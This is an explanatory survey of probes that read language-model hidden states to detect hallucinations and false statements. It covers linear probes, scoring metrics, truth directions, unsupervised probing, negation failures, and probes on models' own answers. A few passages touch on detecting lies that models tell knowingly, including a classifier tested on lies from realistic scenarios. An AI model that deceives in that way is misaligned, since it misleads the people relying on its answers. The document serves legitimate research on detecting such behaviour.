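# Probes on hidden states for detecting hallucinated answers and entities

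## What a hallucination probe is and how it is scored

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing text and uses them to estimate whether the text is false. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers get little warning from the wording. The model's internal numbers differ somewhat between correct and incorrect answers, and the probe uses that difference. The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. Other detectors generate several answers to the same question and compare them, or search the web for every claim. A probe attached to the model that is writing adds only a little arithmetic to numbers the model has already computed.

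### Two kinds of error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger" hunted to extinction in 1885, an animal that never existed. A hallucination in this sense is fluent output that is wrong or invented, judged against facts about the world.

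A contextual hallucination occurs when a model contradicts a document the user supplied. For example, an article may report that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, while the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Anyone can catch this error using the article alone. A contextual hallucination can also be factually true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked what the document states and answers "Paris", it is hallucinating because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were in Paris.

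Bang and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The distinction is coherent but hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it included Wikipedia. Builders of probes for factual error mostly compare answers with reference answers or web searches, which would count Tokyo as an error. The choice of definition matters because a probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on.

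### Hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each layer of a transformer, the standard design, as making two additions to each token's vector. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then computes a second result from that vector alone and adds it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to draw the next token.

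The vector that a token holds at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models probed in *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. A 100-token answer produces 2,900 hidden states, including each token's initial vector. Together they contain about ten million numbers, but many probes read just one hidden state.

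Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. A probe at the last token of the question can therefore only predict an error, while a probe at the last token of the answer can assess the finished reply using information from both the question and the answer.

### The classifier

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines probing as training a separate classifier to predict some property from a trained model's internal representations. The first probes predicted linguistic properties such as tense and part of speech. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used the method to predict whether statements are true.

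The simplest version is the linear probe. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write it as

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b is a number that shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability of an error.

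Suppose the hidden state has three numbers instead of 3,584, with h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.4, 0.8) and b = −0.7. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.6 = 1.7. Adding the bias gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the probe's estimated probability of an error is 73%. A second hidden state, (−0.3, 1.0, −1.0), has a weighted sum of −0.7. Adding the bias gives −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20. Training adjusts w and b, and the language model doesn't change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe has 3,585 trainable parameters, compared with about seven billion parameters in the model.

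If errors occurred mainly when two entries of the hidden state had opposite signs, a small neural network could detect them, but no weighted sum of the entries could. The network in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) computes 256 weighted sums of the hidden state, applies a non-linear function to each, combines the results into 64 values in the same way, and turns those into a probability. On a hidden state of 3,584 numbers, it would have roughly 930,000 trainable parameters.

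A probe with that much capacity can memorise its training labels. Belinkov describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels that could be reproduced only by memorising them. Non-linear probes tended to do well even on these, so their high accuracy on real labels was weaker evidence about the underlying model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) chose a linear probe in *Grounding Probes* for a related reason. A multilayer probe can work out the answer itself, which makes it harder to tell what the hidden state already contained. This matters less to someone who only wants a working detector, for whom memorisation is a problem only if the probe does worse on new text.

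### Building one

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, used an ordinary linear probe as a baseline, and their procedure is typical. They asked Qwen3 models questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers, and split the replies into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing. They labelled a reply correct if it contained the reference answer. This string matching is easy but crude, since a reply that mentions the right answer only to reject it would also be labelled correct.

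Longer text takes more work to label. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search check every name, date and citation, and a human who re-checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84% of them. Labeling errors at that rate limit what a probe can learn and how much we can trust its test score.

Once the labels are ready, the builder runs each question and answer through the unchanged model once and stores the hidden states. Experiments determine which layer and which token to read. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted probes at different layers and kept the layer whose probe did best on the validation set.

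Fitting means adjusting w and b to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy, which is −log p when the answer was wrong and −log(1 − p) when it was right. The toy probability of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 if the answer was wrong and 1.31 if it was right, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Builders usually add a penalty for large weights to discourage memorising. Rathmayr and colleagues needed only 14 to 50 minutes on one data-centre GPU to process 15,090 labelled responses and fit the probe. A probe can also be trained on a target other than correctness. A semantic entropy probe, for instance, learns to predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning if it answered repeatedly.

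The builder then chooses a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. The threshold should be set on validation data, because tuning it on the test set makes the result look better than it is. Only after that should the builder run the probe on the test questions, which were not used in any earlier choice.

Probing a model directly requires access to its weights, or at least its activations. A company can probe its own model, but a customer who receives only text through an online interface cannot. Rathmayr and colleagues work without this access by using an observer model, a second, open model that reads the finished text. The probe then takes the observer's hidden states as input.

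### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a probe has scored ten answers, of which four are wrong.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Truth | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags answers A to E. These include three of the four wrong answers, so recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged, is 75%. They also include two of the six right answers, so the false positive rate is 33%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, is 60%. With a threshold of 0.85, the probe flags only A and B, which raises precision to 100% and lowers the false positive rate to zero, but also lowers recall to 50%.

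AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. Of the wrong answers, A and B each score higher than all six right answers, D scores higher than five, and G scores higher than three. The probe therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

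A probe with a good AUC can still miss many hallucinations when few false alarms are allowed, so many researchers also report recall at a 10% false positive rate. In the example, one false alarm among the six right answers would already be a rate of 17%, so the threshold has to stay above C's 0.80, and recall is 50%. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues built for long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.87 and caught 65% of invented entities at a 10% false positive rate.

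Precision also depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a probe with the same recall of 75% and false positive rate of 33% catches 75 errors and raises about 300 false alarms, so its precision falls to 20%. Rathmayr and colleagues observed this effect when detecting contextual hallucinations. On a test set where 35% of responses contained an error, their best probe had an F1 score of 0.76 (a combined measure of precision and recall) at a threshold of 0.5. On the two text-generating models with error rates near 10%, F1 fell to about 0.40. AUC fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.81 and 0.82.

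Calibration is how closely a probe's scores match the actual frequency of errors. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. For a probe that scores errors, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be wrong. The five highest scores in the table average 0.79, but only 60% of those answers are wrong. The five lowest average 0.21, and 20% of those answers are wrong. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error, which here is 0.10.

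A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score in the table were halved, the order would stay the same, so AUC would still be 0.83, but no score would reach 0.5 and no answer would be flagged.

These scores are informative only when they are measured on data the probe was not trained on. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted a linear probe to all 5,120 entries of an observer model's hidden state. Its AUC was 0.9995 on the responses it was trained on and 0.80 on new ones. Even a linear probe can memorise its training data when it has thousands of weights and only about fifteen thousand examples. Compressing the hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting raised the test AUC to 0.89.

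### Readable information and used information

A high score on unseen data shows that the hidden state carries a signal correlated with error, but not that the model uses that signal to produce its output. Belinkov explains that this is because the builder trains the probe separately, after the model is finished.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave a clear example of a model failing to use information present in its hidden states. They told a small model that one key had the value "apple", inserted filler text, gave a second key the value "banana", added more filler and asked for the first value. When the model named the wrong word, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

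To find out whether a model relies on a signal, researchers have to change the signal and measure the effect on the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased the grammatical information that a probe could read and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that how easily a probe read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

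In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also drive the model's answers. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely and split its hidden states into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting 16 features that mattered to both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. This is one probe on one model, but it shows that a probe's largest weights don't reliably show what drives the output.

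Failed interventions are harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues shifted the hidden states of seven models along the direction separating correct from hallucinated answers, at six strengths, and corrected no errors. They say the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a shift at one layer and one token may be too crude. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. When its experimenters erased a direction that a probe had read with about 80% accuracy, the model's later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps.

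A probe can be useful for flagging errors even if it doesn't detect what causes them. But it may rely on something that only happened to correlate with errors in its training set. If most of the wrong answers there were about obscure people, the probe may have learned to detect obscurity. It would then flag correct answers about obscure people and miss wrong answers about famous ones.

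## Probes that judge written statements true or false

Researchers trained early probes for factual error on short sentences written by people or scripts, rather than on a model's answers to questions. They gave the model these sentences, about half of them false, and trained a classifier on its hidden states to separate true from false. The labels are clean, and the researchers control exactly how the true and false sentences differ.

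### Six topics, one held out

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) starts from the idea that a model needs information about truth to predict text well. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is likely to be followed by a sentence about the other planets. If the continuation depends on whether the first sentence is true, the model's hidden states should contain information about its truth.

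To test this, they assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in templates with values from tables, and made false statements by taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

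Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, passes the 4,096 numbers in the last token's hidden state through hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a sigmoid output. It has about 1.09 million trainable parameters. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned which countries go with which cities would get no help from that when tested on animals. They used two open models from Meta, each with 32 layers. The last column of the table gives results on sentences that OPT-6.7B wrote itself.

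| Layer | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-6.7B, own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 65% | 56% |
| 20 | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| 24 | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| 28 | 73% | 65% | 64% |
| 32 (last) | 71% | 64% | 62% |

Accuracy on the supplied statements was highest in the middle layers. It also varied by topic. At layer 16 of Llama 2, the probe classified 92% of the city statements correctly but only 69% of the statements about chemical elements. The same network trained on representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 54%, so the wording alone provided little information about whether a statement was true. Prompting OPT-6.7B with five labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true also reached 54%. Memorisation can't explain much of the result either, because the probe fitted only 62.5% of its training data when Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, compared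 with 86.4% with the real labels.

For the last column, they gave OPT-6.7B a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept 245 factual sentences that three people had labelled. The best probe ranked these sentences fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, but its accuracy was 64% because it called too many of them true. Using 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of the default 0.5, raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Choosing that threshold required labelled examples of the model's own writing.

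SAPLMA remains a common baseline. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a version of it, and *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by scoring every option and picking the highest-scoring one.

### Truth as a direction

A probe network with a million parameters may find a complicated pattern that has little to do with truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in this space, and a hidden state scores higher the further it lies along that direction. They searched Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

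Their probe needs no fitting, only two averages:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

p = sigmoid(θ·h)

Here μ₊ is the mean hidden state of the true training statements, μ₋ is the mean for the false ones, and h is a new hidden state after subtracting the mean of its dataset. A high p means "true", the reverse of the error probability in the previous section. For example, if the hidden states have two entries, with μ₊ = (1, 0.5) and μ₋ = (−1, −0.5), then θ = (2, 1). If h = (0.4, −0.2), then θ·h = 0.6 and p is 0.65.

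The usual alternative to a difference of means is logistic regression, which fits the weights by minimising cross-entropy. Marks and Tegmark point out that if hidden states also vary along a direction that overlaps with truth, such as topic, logistic regression tilts its weights away from topic to separate the training statements more cleanly. The weights then no longer point along truth. In a difference of means, the topic variation averages out as long as true and false statements cover the same topics.

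On the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly, though the two kinds of sentence share no obvious surface feature. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were merely detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements tended to be improbable.

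They then added θ to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model shifted towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. When the probes were trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 on the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.33, though the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.81 and 0.61. Roy and colleagues corrected no wrong answers when they shifted hidden states in a similar way. The two results are compatible because correcting an answer requires the model to produce a fact, not just to switch between two labels for a given sentence.

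The direction for likely text also moved the 13-billion-parameter model's labels, with a score of 0.70, even though it predicted truth poorly, and this remains unexplained. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Training without labels

Both methods need people to label the training statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted a method that would work even where people can't judge what is true. Their contrast-consistent search uses only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

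They take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". The two hidden states differ in an obvious way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To hide this, they subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" text and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", and training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

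L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for every statement, so the second term penalises a pair unless one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed can satisfy it equally well. Burns and colleagues report whichever reading is more accurate, so 50% is the lowest possible score. The method's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. It was 62% on GPT-J, the only model in the group that writes text from left to right as today's chatbots do.

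Burns and colleagues tested misleading prompts by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). At least in this case, the hidden states contained correct information that was missing from the output.

### The word "not"

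In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on an earlier 30-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on negated sentences. At the fourth-last layer, a SAPLMA-style probe trained on other topics classified 82% of the scientific facts correctly, but only 37% of negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy that far below 50% means the probe was picking up something that correlated negatively with truth on the negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate, the close association between words like "earth", "orbit" and "sun", which is present whether or not the sentence contains "not".

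Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on negated facts rose only a little, to 57%.

Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its loss came close to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04. Such a probe has a very low loss because each pair has one high and one low probability that add up to about 1, but it detects only the word "not". Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but the probes in the reported results had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a network like that can pick up differences that remain after the subtraction.

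Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Only uncontroversial sentences can be labeled reliably, and for those, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". Dropping the labels doesn't help, because the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, also equals 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness in contrast-consistent search, in which the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be truth.

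Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth is Universal* (2024), where they argued that probes fail on negations because truth occupies two dimensions in the hidden states. A general direction separates true statements from false ones regardless of grammar. The second direction is polarity-dependent, so true and false statements switch sides along it when they contain a negation.

The table below shows the effect with invented coordinates. The last two columns give scores from two difference-of-means probes, one trained only on the two affirmative sentences and one trained on all four. A positive score means the probe classifies the sentence as true.

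| Sentence | Truth | General | Polarity-dependent | Trained on affirmative | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | true | +1 | +2 | +10 | +2 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | false | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany | true | +1 | −2 | −6 | +2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | false | −1 | +2 | +6 | −2 |

The first probe's direction is (2, 4). It relies mostly on the polarity-dependent coordinate, so it gets both negated sentences wrong. When the training set includes all four sentences, that coordinate averages zero for both true and false statements, so the direction becomes (2, 0) and the probe classifies every sentence correctly. The same geometry would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better after training on statements together with their negations. It may also explain why adding 550 negated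 sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little, since they were mixed with about 16,000 affirmative ones and could hardly shift the averages.

*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on this idea separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and did about as well on lies that models told in 52 realistic scenarios. This answers the objection about negation, but not the one about properties that coincide with truth. Later results suggest that the general direction captures only part of the signal. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on more than 40 datasets but reached only about 70% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes truth directions that range from general to domain-specific.

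### Harder falsehoods and the models' own answers

Most of these tests used sentences that the tested model had not written, and many of the false ones were absurd. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, quote one from the original six-topic set: "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A model would hardly ever write that, so detecting it is weak evidence that a probe can detect hallucinations. Servedio and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiment and then made it harder in two steps.

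They repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer instead of three and measured 83% accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B and 71% at layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, matching Azaria and Mitchell's results to the nearest percentage point.

In the first harder test, they replaced the absurd falsehoods with plausible ones. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For each true statement, such as one naming a city's country, they put every other country from the dataset into the template and computed each version's perplexity with the model under test. If the true version wasn't among the most plausible 10%, they assumed the model hadn't learned the fact and dropped the statement. Otherwise they drew a false version whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true version's, favouring the most plausible. Many of the resulting false statements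 were more probable under the model than the true ones.

Probes trained and tested on these statements reached 77% at layer 16 of Llama 2. Probes trained on the original, less plausible falsehoods reached 74% on the same test. The best result for OPT-6.7B was 65%. These figures are lower than 83% and 71%, but they show that the probes detect more than improbability. Scores for single topics are rough because some topics had very few statements, such as 116 about animals for Llama 2.

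The second test used answers written by the models. Servedio and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, sampling ten answers per question, and had GPT-4o mini mark each answer against the reference. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 40% and 60% of the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites behind TriviaQA and tested them on answers to questions from the remaining site. Average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the layer and the model. Tuning the threshold made no real difference, and two other question sets gave similar results.

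Servedio and colleagues chose these questions because they wanted cases where the model had some knowledge of the fact but still made errors. If the model always gets a question wrong, it may simply not know the answer, and if it always gets the question right, there are no errors to detect. The selection also keeps a probe from scoring well by recognising only whether a question is hard. If half of the questions in an ordinary test are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct, such a probe will classify 90% of the answers correctly. When the model gets every question right about half the time, the same probe does little better than guessing.

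The selection also makes the test hard because a model that gives the right answer in five samples and a wrong one in the other five assigns similar probability to both, and its hidden states may not clearly indicate which is right. The result is therefore a strict test of whether hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and a pessimistic estimate of how a probe would perform on ordinary queries, where difficulty varies and helps predict errors. Both models are also small and old by now, and Servedio and colleagues say that larger ones might do better.

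### Why a model's own errors are harder to catch

When a probe is given the false statement that hydrogen has atomic number 34, the number came from a random row in a table, and the statement very likely conflicts with the correct number stored in the model. A hallucinated answer, however, comes from the same weights that the probe depends on to detect it. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, a sentence with that birthplace agrees with what the model has stored, and the hidden state may look much like that of a true statement. If the model has learned no birthplace for the politician, it has stored nothing that the sentence could conflict with.

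Some of a model's own errors conflict with information it has stored. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is a likely choice because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few correct endings remain after them. GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Random sampling can also select a wrong word when the model gives the right one a higher probability. A probe trained on supplied statements is most likely to catch errors like these, because the model may contain enough information to reject the finished sentence.

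The same reasoning suggests that such probes suit lies better than hallucinations. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a falsehood that a model produces knowingly to reach some goal, and a hallucination as an unintentional falsehood. A model that lies therefore has the correct information by definition. To detect hallucinations, developers can instead train a probe on the model's own answers, as Orgad and colleagues did in 2024, but the probe's score then depends heavily on which questions are in the test.

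## Probes that judge a model's own short answers: which token and layer to read

An accuracy probe is trained on a model's own graded answers, so its labels are specific to that model. If a small model gets a question wrong and a large one gets it right, the small model's probe trains on an answer labeled incorrect, while the large model's probe trains on one labeled correct.

Anyone building a probe has to choose which token's hidden state it reads. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may name Hartford in its sixth word and then write two more sentences about the city. The hidden states at the end of the question, at "Hartford" and at the final full stop contain different information.

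### Before the model answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, before writing any of the answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They sampled and graded 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were correct, the question entered the training set 20 times labelled "know" and 10 times labelled "don't know", so the target was in effect a probability of 67%. A value head, a small extra output layer, turned the hidden state at the last token of the question into a probability.

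Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model together with the head, so their method is not quite a probe. Training could change the hidden states to make the signal easier to read. On new trivia questions, the scores of their 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUC of 0.86. The scores also responded to information in the prompt. The model's predicted chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

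A high AUC could mean only that the head detects questions that are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training text. On the 650 test questions that only A got right, A's average score was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On the 826 that only B got right, B averaged 0.48 and A averaged 0.41. Each model's scores therefore partly reflected which questions that model in particular could answer, but the gaps are small, and general difficulty probably accounts for much of the signal.

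Later experiments found a similar signal without fine-tuning. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the question alone, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe at the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests, with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

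How much a probe can predict at this stage depends on the task. *HARISSA* (2026) compares probes that read hidden states before and after the answer with a text classifier that uses only the words of the question.

| AUC | Question text only | Hidden state before the answer | Hidden state after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

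Much of a reasoning problem's difficulty can be judged from its wording, but the wording of a medical question is a poor guide to whether the model knows the relevant fact. On MedQA, most of the signal appears only after the model has answered. *HARISSA* fine-tunes the model to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer, which probably widens the gap between probing before and after the answer.

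A stricter way to rule out difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a small model that runs its layers four times per token. Kirin gave the model logic puzzles and probed its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities. On 1,164 further puzzles, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. When given a right and a wrong reply to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain. That figure comes from only 73 pairs, and a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much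 of the information was also in the visible text.

A probe at the end of the question gives every sampled answer to that question the same score, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Reading the answer as well usually helps. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector's AUC on multi-step exam questions rose by 4.9 points as the share of the answer it could read grew from 5% to 100%.

### The token that carries the answer

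Orgad, Toker and colleagues systematically tested which token of a reply to read in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. Five of their ten datasets contained factual questions: TriviaQA, a set of questions about film roles, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) with and without supporting documents, and Google search questions with documents. The other five covered arithmetic, the sentiment of film reviews, inference between sentences, and, in two datasets, working out what a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues count any wrong answer as a hallucination, so many of the errors they study are mistakes of reasoning rather than fact.

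They let the models answer freely rather than in one word, then looked for the exact answer tokens, defined as those whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they found these tokens with simple rules. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy out the short answer and checked that this text occurred in the reply, trying up to five times. They dropped questions for which this failed.

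They then fitted a linear probe at each layer and token position. The signal was strong immediately after the question, weakened as the model began its reply, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again towards the end of the reply but stayed below the peak. Almost all the models and datasets showed this pattern. A plausible reading is that the hidden state after the question reflects whether the model can answer, opening words such as "The capital of" add nothing to this, and the answer itself provides new evidence.

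The table gives their AUC on TriviaQA. The last column uses the lowest probability the model assigned to any token of the exact answer, instead of a probe.

| Model | Probe at end of question | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
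| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer helped mainly one of the four models. It raised AUC by 14 points on Mistral 7B Instruct, but by only two on Llama 3 8B Instruct and one on the base version of Mistral. On both base models, the lowest token probability worked as well as the best probe and needed no training. Moving the probe helped more consistently on arithmetic, where AUC rose from 0.74–0.83 at the last token to 0.92–0.96 at the exact answer. These probes seldom beat output probabilities on datasets they had not been trained on.

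Later researchers have adopted the idea. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) adds exact question tokens, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question whose answer is Columbia. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) objects that finding exact tokens requires the reference answer and often a second model. It proposes reading the last token of the first sentence instead, since models tend to answer early.

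Orgad and colleagues partly answer this objection. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each model extracted the exact answer from its own reply 95% to 99% of the time. A system could therefore do without the reference answer by making another model call. In their main experiments, however, they often located right answers by string matching and wrong ones by asking a model. If the two methods tend to mark slightly different stretches of text, the probe could use that difference, which would make its score a little too high.

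### Repeated errors and scattered errors

A model may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by how the answers were distributed. They trained a separate probe to distinguish each group from the others, using the hidden states from a single answer generated by choosing the most probable token at every step. The AUC ranges below cover the four models.

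| Group | What happens in 30 samples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Refusal | The model declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | The right answer appears at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Two competing | A right and a wrong answer appear at similar rates, at least 5 times each | 0.61–0.68 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

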